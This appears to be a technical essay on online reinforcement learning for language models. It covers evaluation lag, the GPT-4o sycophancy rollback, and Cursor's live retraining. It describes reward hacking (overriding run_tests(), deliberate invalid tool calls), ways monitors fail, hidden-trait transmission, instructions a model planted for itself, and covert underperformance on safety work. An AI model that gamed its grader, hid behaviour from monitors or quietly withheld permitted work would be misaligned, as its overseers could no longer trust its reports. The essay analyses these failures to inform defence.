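### How many updates pass during a test

In one published experiment, Qwen3 4B learned to cheat on programming problems by exploiting a loophole in the tests. The 200-step run took about three hours, or 54 seconds a step. The model found the loophole after 80 to 100 steps, which is 72 to 90 minutes.

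Suppose a developer saves a checkpoint at step 100 and runs an hour-long evaluation on it. Training continues for another 67 steps, so the result arrives at step 167, with only a sixth of the run left. If someone then needs half an hour to read the result and decide what to do, the run finishes first. In general,

$$\text{steps that pass} = \frac{\text{time to test} + \text{time to decide}}{\text{time per step}}$$

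People have more time to react per update in a large run than in the small experiments where researchers usually study these failures, although each wasted hour costs far more. At Olmo 3's pace of about 1,000 seconds a step, a run would complete fewer than four steps during an hour-long test and would reach step 100 after 28 hours.

OpenAI's updates to GPT-4o followed a slower cycle, with five major releases in roughly the first year after the model's launch in May 2024, or about one every ten weeks. Each involved fine-tuning on stored answers followed by reinforcement learning, so the cycle was not purely offline, but OpenAI had to review every candidate before release. An hour-long test takes less than a thousandth of a ten-week cycle, compared with a third of a three-hour run.

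Reacting late during training usually wastes computing time but does no lasting damage, because the developer can return to an earlier checkpoint. Pausing the run during each test removes the problem but leaves machines idle. Developers can also reduce the need to react, for example by freezing the labels so that the grader can't change along with the policy.

A quick automatic test catches only the faults it measures. When Lanchantin and colleagues trained their model online on chat requests alone, its chat scores rose while its MATH-500 score fell from 47.4 to 35.0, a decline that chat scores alone would not have revealed.

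### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

When a model is already in public use, a late reaction affects people. On 24 April 2025, OpenAI began releasing a version of GPT-4o that turned out to be sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI's first account of the episode.

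OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives the timetable of the release and its reversal. The release finished on Friday. Staff monitored early use over the weekend, and by Sunday they could see that the model was misbehaving. Late that night they changed the system prompt, the instructions the model receives with each conversation, to reduce the harm. On Monday they began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. The episode lasted about five days.

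The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial in separate tests. One was a new reward based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI initially assessed that the changes together had weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. The company did not isolate each change's effect.

OpenAI had finished training the model and run its usual checks before the release, so late inspection was not the problem. The automatic evaluations looked good, and so did an A/B test, in which a small group of users received the new model. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy and went ahead. The A/B test could not fill that gap because it relied partly on the same thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings that had gone into the reward. If users like flattery, training on their ratings will make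 the model flatter them, and the flattery will then raise the model's score on any test based on those ratings.

The software developer Willison, in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*, highlighted OpenAI's admission that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback". Speed here means how soon a user judges an answer, which is unrelated to the synchronisation interval. A user can rate an answer within seconds but may need weeks to find out whether its advice was any good. A loop that has to learn quickly can use only the immediate ratings.

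OpenAI responded by adding sycophancy tests to its release process and allowing concerns about a model's behaviour to block a launch even when its metrics are good. It also planned to give more weight to hands-on testing and, in some cases, to let volunteers try a model before its release.

### Products that retrain on live use

The coding tool Cursor shortened the cycle from weeks to hours. Its Tab model suggests a programmer's next edit, which the programmer can accept by pressing the Tab key. *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* (Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, September 2025) describes how the company trained the model on whether programmers accepted its suggestions. Releasing a checkpoint and collecting the data for the next step took 1.5 to 2 hours. At 400 million requests a day, the model handled 25 to 33 million in that time.

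A simplified version of the reward gives 0.75 for an accepted suggestion, −0.25 for a rejected one and 0 for staying silent. If the chance of acceptance is $p$, the expected reward for making a suggestion is

$$0.75p - 0.25(1-p) = p - 0.25$$

The model therefore does best by suggesting something only when it has more than a 25% chance of being right. The new model made 21% fewer suggestions than its predecessor, and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate. Multiplying 0.79 by 1.28 gives 1.01, so the number of accepted suggestions hardly changed. Almost all the improvement came from leaving out suggestions that users would have rejected.

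Cursor then applied the method to Composer, a model that carries out longer coding tasks. In March 2026, Jackson, Trapani and colleagues reported in *Improving Composer through real-time RL* that they could release a new checkpoint every five hours. Each cycle collects billions of tokens from user interactions, turns users' responses into rewards and updates the weights. Users receive the new checkpoint only if it passes a set of automatic tests without a significant drop. In an A/B test, the share of Composer's edits that stayed in users' code rose by 2.28%, and dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%.

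Composer also found two ways to cheat. One involved invalid tool calls, which are malformed requests to read a file or run a command. The company had been discarding examples that contained them, so those attempts never received a negative reward. Composer learned to make invalid calls on purpose when it was likely to fail a task. Developers routinely discard malformed examples when they clean a stored dataset. This is harmless there because the model that wrote the examples can't change its behavior in response, whereas Composer could adapt to the rule in the online loop. The team fixed the problem by counting invalid calls as failures.

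In the second case, Composer learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, because it received no penalty for code it hadn't written. The share of responses with edits began to fall sharply. Staff noticed and changed the reward.

Both faults affected quantities that the company could measure within hours. A fault like GPT-4o's sycophancy would be harder to catch. OpenAI took about three days from the start of the release to recognise it, enough time for 14 Composer updates or about 40 Tab updates. The test before each release may also miss slow decline. If every update made a model 0.5% worse and the test compared it only with the previous version, each drop might look insignificant, but after 14 updates the loss would be almost 7%. Comparing each checkpoint with a fixed older one would reveal the decline.

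SpaceX bought Cursor in August 2026 and renamed the product Grok Build on 30 November, as Engadget's *Cursor has been officially Grok-ified* (2026) reported. Before the name change, Robinson described the company's safeguards in a conference talk, *Recursive Model Improvement* (2026). The company tested checkpoints continuously, sorted users' complaints by type, and had its own engineers work with the models every day. AI agents also watched the training runs and could page a researcher when something broke. Robinson's example was an outage that might otherwise go unnoticed for six hours, twice as long as the three-hour cheating experiment. Outages are easier to detect than cheating, because a training run keeps working normally after the model learns to cheat.

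Other developers can now build similar products. RLinf's *A First Look at the “Last Mile” of Agent Deployment* describes an open-source loop that trains on accepted and rejected code suggestions. The loop records a rejection if the user does not press Tab within ten seconds, even if the user is still thinking.

### Earlier discovery and cheaper repeats

Jackson, Trapani and colleagues argue that live use makes cheating a greater risk but also easier to detect. A model that cheats in a simulated task just gets a higher score, whereas real users complain when their code doesn't work, so each attempt to cheat becomes a bug report. The argument is convincing for broken tool calls and missing edits, which stop people from getting their work done. It fails where users like the fault, as many liked the model's sycophancy in OpenAI's A/B test. Even then, wide use exposed the problem within days,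 after pre-release checks had missed it.

Frequent updates also make the cause of a fault easier to find. OpenAI combined several changes into one release and could later say only that each might have contributed to the fault that followed. A developer who releases one small change every few hours can compare the versions before and after a fault appeared, provided the fault shows up quickly.

Short runs are also cheap to repeat. Manifund, a research funding site, lists the computing costs of the cheating experiment as $7,909, including tests of several countermeasures. Another researcher reported there that the result replicates. *Can steering vectors drive gradient routing?* describes a version on a single processor that took 5 hours, down from more than 40. It was faster partly because every batch in the first 30 steps included four examples of cheating, so this version can be used to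 test countermeasures but not to measure how soon a model would find the loophole by itself.

Because runs can fail quickly, Song, Xu and colleagues recommend that developers first make short trial runs at several intervals and learning rates, let some of them collapse, and use the results to choose a combination for the main run. The trials have to use the same model and training set-up as the main run, since Qwen3-8B and the Llama models failed at different times. The chosen settings still need a test over the full planned length.

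## What can people inspect before and during training?

Before an online run, people can read the prompts, the grader and the model's environment, but not the answers. This disadvantage is smaller than it seems, because people who read stored data miss some of what a model learns from it, and software can now check every answer in a large online run. The software also misses faults. In late 2026, OpenAI described one that its monitors had mostly failed to flag and that its researchers noticed in their own work.

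### What exists before the first update

A stored dataset holds still. People can sample it, search it, filter it and return to it months later with a new question.

| Object | Offline pipeline | Online loop |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts | Before training | Before training |
| Answers | Before training | Only after the current policy has written them |
| Filter or grader | Before training, on the answers it will judge | Before training, but on answers from an earlier policy |
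| Tools, files and tests the model can touch | Only while generating the data | Before training |
| Checkpoints | During and after training | During and after training |

In both cases, the number of answers makes them hard to inspect. The three-hour experiment in which Qwen3-4B learned to cheat produced 256 answers at each of its 200 steps, or 51,200 in all. At a minute per answer, one person would need about 850 hours to read them. One round of Rufus-Air's reasoning stage, with 4,096 rollouts, would take about 68 hours at that pace.

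So people read samples, and the chance that a random sample shows a fault at least once follows the same formula as pass@k. Before training, Qwen3-4B cheated or tried to cheat in 0.09% of its answers. For a 95% chance of seeing a case, someone would have to read about 3,300 answers, which would take 55 hours at a minute each. Once a fifth of the answers involve cheating, reading ten gives an 89% chance.

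This arithmetic also applies to a stored dataset, where the result stays true for longer. In an online loop, someone who read 3,300 of the model's answers on the first day would learn that cheating was very rare, but that would no longer be true 100 steps later.

### Predicting what a dataset will do

Offline, developers can also test a dataset for its likely effect on the model before they train on it. Runjin Chen, Andy Arditi and colleagues introduced one such test in *Persona Vectors* (2025). It uses activations, the numbers a model computes internally as it processes text. To find the activation direction for a trait such as flattery, they have the model write some answers that show the trait and some that don't, then subtract the second group's average activations from the first group's. Lambert notes that the procedure needs only a description of the trait in ordinary language.

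To screen a dataset, the software compares each stored answer $y_i$ with the answer $y_i'$ that the model would have given to the same prompt $x_i$:

$$\Delta P = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\big[a(x_i,y_i)-a(x_i,y_i')\big]\cdot \hat{v}$$

Here $a$ is the average activation over an answer, $\hat{v}$ is the trait's direction scaled to length one, and $N$ is the number of examples. A large positive value means the stored answers lie further along the trait's direction than the model's own answers, so training on them should strengthen the trait. In experiments, this difference predicted how the model's personality changed after fine-tuning. People can also use it to find individual examples to remove.

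The formula gives nothing useful in an online loop. There the model's own answers are the training data, so $y_i$ and $y_i'$ come from the same distribution and the difference averages zero. The update gets its direction from the scores, so an online version would have to weight each answer by its advantage $A_i$:

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}A_i\; a(x_i,y_i)\cdot \hat{v}$$

Suppose half of the answers flatter the user and have a projection of 1 on the flattery direction, while the rest have a projection of 0. If flattering answers pass the grader 75% of the time and the others 25%, their average advantages are 0.25 and −0.25, and the measure is 0.125. If both kinds pass equally often, it is zero. The software could calculate this for each batch before the update. But it forecasts only one update at a time, whereas the offline test covers the whole run. Both versions can find only traits that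 somebody thought to look for.

### What reading the data missed

The strongest evidence that reading is not enough comes from subliminal learning, which Cloud and colleagues reported in 2025. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, summarise the basic experiment:

1. The researchers instruct a teacher model to love cats, then ask it to continue sequences of three-digit numbers.
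2. A filter deletes every reply that contains anything except numbers and separators.
3. A student fine-tunes on the replies that are left, without the instruction about cats.
4. The researchers ask the student for its favourite animal, and it names cats far more often than before.

Someone auditing this dataset would find only numbers. The same thing happened when the teachers produced code or written reasoning instead of numbers, and when their trait was misalignment, a general tendency towards harmful behaviour.

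Cloud and colleagues proved a result that helps to explain this. Suppose teacher and student start from the same weights, and the teacher has since moved by a small amount $\delta_T$. On an input $x$, its outputs have changed by about $J(x)\,\delta_T$, where $J(x)$ holds the derivatives of the outputs with respect to the weights. If the student takes one small gradient step to reduce the squared difference between its outputs and the teacher's, it moves by $\delta_S = \eta\,\mathbb{E}_x[J(x)^\top J(x)\,\delta_T]$, where $\eta$ is the learning rate. Then

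$$\delta_T \cdot \delta_S = \eta\,\mathbb{E}_x\,\|J(x)\,\delta_T\|^2 \ge 0$$

A squared length can't be negative, so the student never moves away from the teacher, whatever the inputs are about. The result doesn't establish how far the student moves or whether it will pick up a particular trait.

This reasoning fails when the teacher and student have different starting weights. Xie and Hu reported that the effect disappears in that case, but later experiments found a weak version of it. *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (Tang, Anand and Paulo, 2026) measured how often a student's preference for an animal ended up stronger than that of any student in a control group. Among small Pythia models, this happened in 97% of runs when teacher and student were the same model, and in 19% when they differed in both their starting weights and the order of their training data. In the runs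 where it happened, the median rise in the animal's probability was 35 percentage points for the same model and under one point for different ones. Olmo 3 Think learned from QwQ-32B and DeepSeek R1, which are unrelated to it, so its stored data are the less worrying kind.

The effect may also depend on how the student learns. Nief and colleagues found it when they used LoRA, which freezes the original weights and trains small matrices added to them, but not when they trained all the weights. With LoRA, the effect was strongest at intermediate matrix sizes. It also depended on the system prompt. One student named wolves in 50% of its answers when it had the same system prompt as in training and in 13% without a system prompt, compared with 9% before training. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) also found the effect only with this kind of low-rank training. Tang, Anand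 and Paulo did find it when training all the weights of a 160-million-parameter model, so it isn't purely an artefact of LoRA. It is still unclear how strong the effect is when all the weights of a large model are trained.

A trait can survive several rounds of this. In *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression*, Vo, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) passed a preference for owls down ten generations of a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model. Each generation was a fresh copy of the base model, trained only on numbers that the previous generation had written. The first teacher mentioned owls in every answer, its students in 56% of answers, and the tenth generation in 21%. The base model never mentioned owls in 300 attempts.

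When the researchers removed the default system prompt, the tenth generation stopped mentioning owls completely. Its activations still leaned in the owl direction on every test prompt, and adding its shift in activations to the untouched base model made that model talk about owls. A developer who had tested the model's behaviour without the usual prompt would have concluded that the trait was gone. (The three chains were partly chosen because their teachers wrote enough usable numbers, so the rates don't describe an average teacher.)

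Inspecting a dataset still lets people remove visible faults, such as leaked test questions and broken reasoning, but it can't show that the teacher has no hidden trait to pass on. Tang, Anand and Paulo found that two teachers with about the same preference could pass on very different amounts of it, depending on where it was stated in the teachers' own training documents. A careful audit would therefore cover the teacher's training data as well as the student's. *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (2026) instead compares the changes that several datasets produce in a student's weights. Each task causes some changes of its own, so the part common to all the datasets should be the hidden trait.

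### When the model is its own teacher

In a fully online loop, the teacher and student are the same model with the same weights. Subliminal learning is strongest between models this closely related, but here $\delta_T$ is zero, so the teacher has nothing to pass on. If the copy generating the data is a few updates old, $\delta_T$ points back toward the model's earlier weights, and imitating that copy would slow the model's change.

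An online loop can strengthen a trait that the model already has, though. Suppose answers written in one of the model's habitual styles score slightly higher. Each update then favours that style, even if a filter deletes explicit mentions of it. Subliminal transfer offline requires a teacher that differs from the student, but online a trait only has to correlate with the score. Such a correlation has fewer ways to arise when a program compares final answers than when a judge model with its own biases scores them.

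A model can also pick up traits from other models in the loop. Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues (2026) tested this with on-policy distillation in *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods*. They fine-tuned a teacher on bad advice, which made it misaligned. The student started as the original, well-behaved model, and the teacher only scored its answers to harmless prompts. The student still became misaligned, more so than a student fine-tuned on the teacher's answers. Tang, Anand and Paulo found the same with animal preferences. A few hundred distinct texts, used repeatedly, had about 90% of the effect of 20,000.

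In these loops, the teacher's influence is in the feedback, so people have to inspect the feedback as well as the rollouts. When Tang, Anand and Paulo removed animal names from the tokens the teacher could score, transfer fell sharply, although some remained.

The model may also carry a trait from an earlier offline stage, because most online loops start from a model fine-tuned on stored answers. Vo and colleagues saw the trait they studied fade, but they restarted from the base model in every generation, whereas an online loop keeps training the same model. They suggest repeating the experiment with continual training to see whether a trait can grow.

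### Watching for a known fault

The most careful test of automated review so far used the Qwen3-4B cheating problem. Each programming task called a function named `run_tests()` to check the solution, and the model could replace the tests by defining its own version of that function. Nobody told it that this was possible. After training, it cheated on about 79% of evaluation problems, compared with about 0% for the untrained model and for a model trained with the loophole closed.

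Researchers then added a monitor that looked for cheating. They used it either as a penalty, which lowered the reward of any answer it flagged, or as a screen, which removed flagged answers from the update. With a perfect monitor, cheating stayed at about 0% under the penalty and 0.9% under the screen. Screening left slightly more because a removed answer isn't penalized, as with Composer's discarded tool calls. The researchers also tested imperfect monitors, including a probe, a small classifier that reads the model's activations. The probe prevented cheating in all three runs as a penalty, but cheating took over in one of the three runs that used it as a screen. An AI judge also gave some protection as a penalty, but two of its three screening runs failed.

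Three runs per setting is very few, and the probe had learned from examples of the same kind of cheating. *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (Wong, Engels and Nanda, 2026) used ten runs per setting and trained its standard probe on other kinds of data, which is closer to the position of a developer who doesn't know what the model will do. Training a model against a monitor can weaken the monitor, and most of these runs ended in cheating despite the penalties.

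The monitors' accuracy before training did not reliably predict how useful they were during it. Four AI judges did about equally well on a fixed set of examples, but a model trained under the strongest, GLM 5.1, solved 19.4% of the test problems honestly, compared with 12.7% under Qwen3 235B. In another task, the model wrote short biographies and could raise its score by inventing facts. A probe caught 68% of the bad examples in its training data but only about 30% of those that appeared during the run.

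Even a good monitor can leave cheating profitable. Wong and colleagues gave 3.0 points for passing the tests and 0.5 for code that compiled, and took away 3.0 when the monitor flagged an answer. If the monitor is right 90% of the time, cheating earns 0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 3.5 = 0.8 on average. An honest attempt at a problem that the model solves with probability $s$ earns

$$s\,(0.9 \times 3.5 + 0.1 \times 0.5) + (1-s)\,(0.9 \times 0.5 - 0.1 \times 2.5) = 0.2 + 3s$$

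So cheating earns more reward on average than an honest attempt on any problem that the model solves less than 20% of the time, which was its average solve rate at the start. Raising the penalty to 4.0 would make cheating earn less than failing honestly, but it would also increase the punishment for correct answers that the monitor wrongly flags. Easier problems also reduce cheating. Even without a monitor, only 60% of runs ended in cheating when the model could solve about half the problems at the start, compared with all runs on the hard set.

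Wong and colleagues cut invented facts in the biography task by 86 percentage points by using a stronger judge, a lower threshold for flagging and easier problems. The best version with a probe cut them by only 9 points. They conclude that no method removed reward hacking completely without reducing performance somewhat, and that monitoring can't replace a well-designed environment.

The control runs support them. Closing the loophole brought cheating to about 0% with no monitor, and people could have found the loophole in the environment's code before training began. That code is short and fixed, and people can try to exploit it themselves before the model does. This is the closest equivalent to auditing a dataset for an online loop. It works for faults in the environment, but less well for a learned judge, because nobody can list a judge's weaknesses by reading it.

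### Reading transcripts by machine

When a model uses tools, it produces long transcripts of its reasoning, commands and results. The UK AI Security Institute's *A pipeline for transcript analysis using Inspect Scout* describes how to review thousands of them. Reviewers first read a few by hand to learn what a problem looks like. Then they build a scanner, often another language model given a specific question, and compare its answers with human labels before relying on it. In *Analyzing Transcripts from AI Agent Evaluations*, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation reports that such tools helped it find and fix cases of models cheating on its tests. Both organisations developed the method for evaluations, but it applies equally to saved rollouts.

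Scanners greatly reduce the amount of reading, but when a fault is rare, most of the answers they flag are false alarms. At the initial cheating rate of 0.09%, the same 51,200 answers would include 46 cases of cheating. A scanner that catches 90% of those cases and wrongly flags 5% of the other answers would flag about 2,600 answers, including 41 actual cases. Reading the flagged answers would take 43 hours, instead of 850 for the full set.

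OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) requires monitoring for all reinforcement learning with tools on models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. Classifiers examine the model's activations at every token and pass suspicious cases to automated investigators, which read the whole sequence of actions. The company aims to send an alert within 30 minutes. If staff can't rule out a serious breach within another 30 minutes, they are expected to pause the activity. The monitoring adds about 20% to the computing cost of the activity it covers.

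An offline pipeline rarely gets this kind of scrutiny at every token, but OpenAI introduced it only in August 2026, after its agents had broken into Hugging Face's systems. Earlier monitoring had left out some training runs that used tools, and some problems went unnoticed for weeks. Mediafax's *OpenAI dezvăluie șase noi incidente de siguranță AI* (2026) reports that on 18 July an unreleased model wrote instructions into its own working summaries, including one to ignore the developer's messages, and that staff discovered this on 9 August. During the training of GPT-5.6 Sol, 2.15% of the monitored summaries contained instructions to hide mistakes or misbehaviour, compared with 0.27% for GPT-6 Astra.

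Some of these incidents broke the assumption that sampled rollouts are independent. Engadget's *OpenAI reveals more instances of concerning AI model behaviors during testing* (2026) describes models in training that used an internal software repository as a message board, so agents in separate runs could read and use one another's notes. A reviewer who assumes independence would miss this, because each transcript shows only one side of the exchange. This kind of exchange can't happen among the stored answers in a synthetic dataset.

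### A fault that monitors mostly missed

In August 2026, OpenAI researchers who used GPT-6 Astra for safety research noticed that it kept adding unnecessary steps, dropping solutions that worked and reporting obstacles that didn't exist. One project was stuck for days until the researcher switched to another model. Zvi Mowshowitz's *GPT-6 Astra Covertly Underperforms on Safety Research Tasks* (2026) quotes at length from OpenAI's November report on the behaviour. In most of the affected sessions, the model's written reasoning contained no clear decision to underperform, and OpenAI's monitors didn't flag the behaviour as misalignment.

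To measure it, OpenAI built pairs of coding tasks with the same technical content. The names, comments and documentation presented one task in each pair as safety research and the other as capabilities work. Astra completed about 10% of the items on a hidden checklist in the safety version and about 16% in the capabilities version. GPT-5.6 Sol showed essentially no gap.

Someone reading transcripts one at a time would be very unlikely to notice this, because an agent that completes 10% of a difficult task looks much like one that completes 16%. By a standard calculation, detecting such a gap 80% of the time requires about 490 independent checklist items in each version. Someone also has to suspect the cause and build the comparison.

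According to *OpenAI 自曝 GPT-6 Astra 异常行为* (2026), from the Chinese news site IT之家, OpenAI found that leaving out open refusals reduced the gap only from 6 points to 5. Leaving out every session in which the model's reasoning expressed even a brief ethical doubt reduced it to 0.75. The simplest hypothesis is therefore that the model was too cautious about work such as training models to escape monitoring. OpenAI found no sign of a strategy to obstruct safety research, though it could not rule out motives that the model never wrote down.

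The gap was close to zero at the start of reinforcement learning and grew to 6 points during it. In some tests, one grader scored covert underperformance higher than an open refusal or a full attempt, but OpenAI couldn't establish that this grader was the cause. An offline stage may also have contributed. The gap disappeared when OpenAI subtracted one fine-tuning dataset's weight changes from the final model, but in other experiments that dataset alone didn't account for the behaviour. OpenAI could do this subtraction because a stored dataset is a separate object whose effect people can isolate. One grader's influence is harder to remove because it also shaped the answers that every later update learned from.

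Monitors that read a model's reasoning may become less useful. OpenAI says in its safety overview of Astra that models of this class could evade such monitors when testers told them to try, although Astra broke security and safety restrictions less often overall than its predecessor.

The newsletter Transformer reports that Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, had early access to Astra but judged its own tests to be of limited use because the model so often recognised that it was being tested. OpenAI had evidence from its employees' daily work. Astra's reasoning contained an explicit decision to hold back help without telling the user in 0.25% of their safety requests, compared with 0.11% of their capabilities requests. Outsiders who receive only a checkpoint can't make this comparison without records of real use or the transcripts from training.

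## Do errors compound within a single training run?

Errors can compound within a single run, depending on what feeds them back into training and what corrects them. One code model more than tripled its score in 50 updates and had lost almost all of it by update 200. Models that write their own practice problems often improve for a few rounds and then decline. Using a program to check the problems can make this loop much more stable. Cheating that a grader rewards can also spread to unrelated behaviour, although training on a fixed dataset of bad examples can have the same effect.

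### When a flaw grows and when it fades

Let $e_t$ be the size of a flaw after $t$ updates, such as the share of answers that cheat. A simple model of its growth is

$$e_{t+1} = a\,e_t + \delta$$

Here each update multiplies the existing error by $a$ and adds new error $\delta$. The error compounds if $a$ is above 1. With $\delta = 0$ and $a = 1.01$, it grows 7.3-fold in 200 updates but by only 5% in five.

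If $a$ is below 1, old errors fade, and when each update adds a new error of $\delta$, the total levels off at $\delta/(1-a)$. With $a = 0.9$ and $\delta$ equal to 0.1 percentage points, a flaw that starts at zero never exceeds one point. If $a$ is exactly 1, errors add up without compounding, and the same $\delta$ produces 20 points in 200 updates.

Five offline rounds can amplify a flaw as much as 200 online updates can, because a round can contain hundreds of updates and change the model as much as a long stretch of online training does. If each round multiplied the flaw by 1.49, as 40 updates at 1.01 each would, the total growth would again be 7.3-fold. The difference is that the flaw can affect the training data 200 times online but only five times offline, because offline data stay fixed during each round.

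The value of $a$ also changes during a run. When Qwen3-4B learned to cheat on programming tests, the share of answers that involved cheating rose from 0.09% to about 79% in 200 updates. The odds of cheating grew about 4,200-fold, or 4.3% per update on average. The share has to grow more slowly as it approaches 100%.

A policy can feed its flaws back into training in three ways:

1. It writes the answers it learns from. As a rewarded flaw becomes more common, more answers in each batch reinforce it.
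2. It may influence its grader. When a model's own majority vote supplied the labels, for example, training ended with the same answer to every problem.
3. It may write its own tasks, and so fill its training with problems that are faulty or that suit its mistakes.

### A code model that rose and fell

In the simplest case, the tasks and the grader stay the same and only the answers change. Lin (2026), in *Self-Improvement Can Self-Regress*, trained Qwen-2.5-7B on competitive programming problems with REINFORCE, a basic policy-gradient algorithm. The model wrote 16 programs per problem, and an automatic grader scored each program 1 if it worked and 0 if it didn't. The share of working programs rose from 25% to 81% in the first 50 updates, then fell to near zero by update 200. Lin ran this experiment once, to see the shape of the curve.

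The model's reward collapsed too, so it wasn't exploiting the grader. According to Lin, continued training narrowed the model's answers around brittle patterns that had once earned a reward. The algorithm may have made recovery harder, because this version of REINFORCE doesn't subtract the group's average score. A program that scores 0 therefore has no effect on the update, and once every program fails, the model stops learning.

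Lin also restarted training from three checkpoints of this run, for 20 updates each.

| Checkpoint | Score at the start | Score after 20 updates |
|---|---|---|
| Update 50 | 63% | 81% |
| Update 100 | 31% | 77% |
| Update 150 | 41% | 0% |

The checkpoint from update 150 started with a higher score than the one from update 100, but it failed and the earlier one didn't. This suggests that damage was building up without showing in the score, which is consistent with compounding errors. But these are single runs, and scores at individual updates are noisy.

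Unstable updates could also have caused the collapse. Lin used a learning rate of 10⁻⁶, the highest that Song, Xu and colleagues tried in their experiments on stale answers. At that rate, their Llama models collapsed after 32 updates. But the learning rate can't be the whole explanation, because *Absolute Zero* (Zhao, Wu and colleagues, 2025) used the same rate, and its 7-billion-parameter model was still improving after 200 steps.

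### Three ways to stop the fall

Lin then trained models in chains of ten short campaigns, each with up to 20 updates, and compared three remedies:

- Early stopping carries forward the checkpoint with the highest score and limits the next campaign to three updates more than the last one needed to reach its peak.
- A memory system called CARE compares each campaign's final score with its peak. It then decides whether to repeat the strategy, try a shorter campaign or reject the result.
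- GRPO replaces REINFORCE and scores each answer relative to the others in its group.

The table shows the percentage of problems solved at the end of the chain, with 95% intervals where Lin reports them and the number of runs in brackets.

| Method | 3B model | 7B model |
|---|---|---|
| REINFORCE alone | 4.9, 2.1–9.5 (5) | 11.8, 5.2–18.3 (5) |
| REINFORCE with memory | 9.5, 6.3–12.7 (5) | 13.8, 2.8–27.3 (5) |
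| REINFORCE with early stopping | 8.2 (5) | 22.2, 14.1–28.0 (3) |
| GRPO alone | 6.8 (4 or 5) | 20.7, 15.7–25.1 (5) |
| GRPO with memory | 4.7 (4 or 5) | 20.4, 10.9–28.6 (5) |
| GRPO with early stopping | Not run | 17.0, 0.0–28.1 (3) |

For the larger model, early stopping and GRPO each nearly doubled the final score, though the intervals for early stopping and REINFORCE alone overlap. Memory made little difference for the larger model but helped the smaller, 3B model. In five pairs of 3B runs with matching random seeds, the runs with memory scored higher in four, and the estimated advantage was between 0.4 and 8.9 points.

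Within campaigns, the larger model's score fell almost as far under GRPO as under REINFORCE, dropping an average of 16.5 points from its peak to the end of a campaign, compared with 17.6. But under GRPO, successive campaigns lost less of what earlier ones had gained. Of the three chains of campaigns that combined GRPO with early stopping, two went well and one failed. The model in the failed chain still solved about a third of the problems after nine campaigns, then dropped to zero in the tenth.

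KL penalties didn't help either. In a separate test with three campaigns of 50 updates, the final score was 22% without a penalty, 8% with a fixed penalty and 0% with a penalty that increased over time. Lin suggests that the penalty kept the model in each new campaign close to the damaged model from the previous one.

Lin also reports that collapses came late, on average at update 16.7 of 20 (a chart in the same paper gives 15.6). By then the campaign was ending, so a check between campaigns came too late. This timing is doubtful, because Lin counts a collapse from when the score drops below 30% of its peak, and only about a quarter of the campaigns ended below that level. The average covers nearly all of them, so it may mostly reflect when the campaigns ended. The highest of 20 noisy scores will also usually be above the last one, even if the model hasn't changed.

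The decline over whole chains is easier to believe, since the larger model solved 25% of the problems before training and 11.8% after ten campaigns. It is less clear how much ability the model lost, because on a separate set of Python problems, three models averaged 41.5% after five campaigns without any remedy, compared with 34.2% for an untouched 32-billion-parameter model. Lin's main results also come from one family of models, though a single 20-update run with Gemma-3-4B followed the same pattern, rising from zero to 32.8% and then falling back to zero.

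### When the model writes its own tasks

In Absolute Zero, one model both proposes and solves programming tasks, starting from a single trivial program that returns its input. A round has four steps:

1. The model proposes a program and an input for it.
2. Python runs the program twice. The software discards it if it fails, uses a forbidden package or gives two different outputs.
3. The model attempts a puzzle based on the program, such as predicting its output or finding an input that produces a given output. Python checks the answer.
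4. The model receives a reward for correct solutions and another for useful tasks. If it solves a task in a share $s$ of its attempts, the task earns $1 - s$, or nothing if $s$ is 0 or 1.

The second reward pushes the model towards tasks that it can only just solve. The 7-billion-parameter coding version of Qwen2.5 improved from 40.2 to 50.4 on a combined measure of mathematics and coding, 1.8 points above the best comparable model trained on human-written problems. Larger models gained more, from 5.7 points at 3 billion parameters to 13.2 at 14 billion. Training the model to propose better tasks made only a small difference. When Zhao and colleagues trained only the solving role, the base version of the 7-billion-parameter model scored 1.4 points lower than when they trained both roles.

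They also found a worrying passage about outsmarting intelligent machines and less intelligent humans in the reasoning of a Llama model trained this way. They call it an "uh-oh moment" and recommend oversight, but an isolated passage doesn't show that the loop was making such reasoning more common.

Python does two jobs in this loop. It supplies the right answers, and it keeps broken tasks out of training. Huang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *R-Zero*, removed both safeguards by moving to mathematics problems without any outside check. A Challenger writes problems and a Solver answers each one ten times, with the Solver's most common answer serving as the label. If a share $\hat p$ of the answers agree with it, the problem earns

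$$1 - 2\left|\hat p - \tfrac{1}{2}\right|$$

minus a penalty for resembling other problems in the batch. The reward is highest when half of the answers agree. The Solver then trains on problems where three to seven of its ten answers matched. This selects problems that are hard enough to teach something, but they are also problems on which the majority vote is less reliable.

Qwen3-4B gained about 6.5 points on mathematics benchmarks over three rounds, while the labels got worse, as judged by Google's Gemini. The table compares this version, in which the Challenger and Solver are separate copies of the model, with one in which they share weights.

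| Round | Correct labels, separate | Maths score, separate | Correct labels, shared | Maths score, shared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 71.0% | 48.1 | 63.4% | 47.3 |
| 2 | 56.2% | 48.4 | 46.6% | 47.0 |
| 3 | 48.8% | 49.1 | 32.6% | 45.6 |
| 4 | 42.2% | 46.5 | 33.8% | 43.9 |

With GPT-4o as the judge, label accuracy was higher but also fell, from 79% to 69% and then 63% over three rounds.

These errors accumulated, but they didn't grow at a constant compound rate. Wrong labels rose by about 15 points, then 7, then 7, whereas a constant $a$ above 1 would have made each increase larger than the last. Part of the rise came from harder problems. The first-round Solver solved 59% of the first round's problems but only 47% of the third round's.

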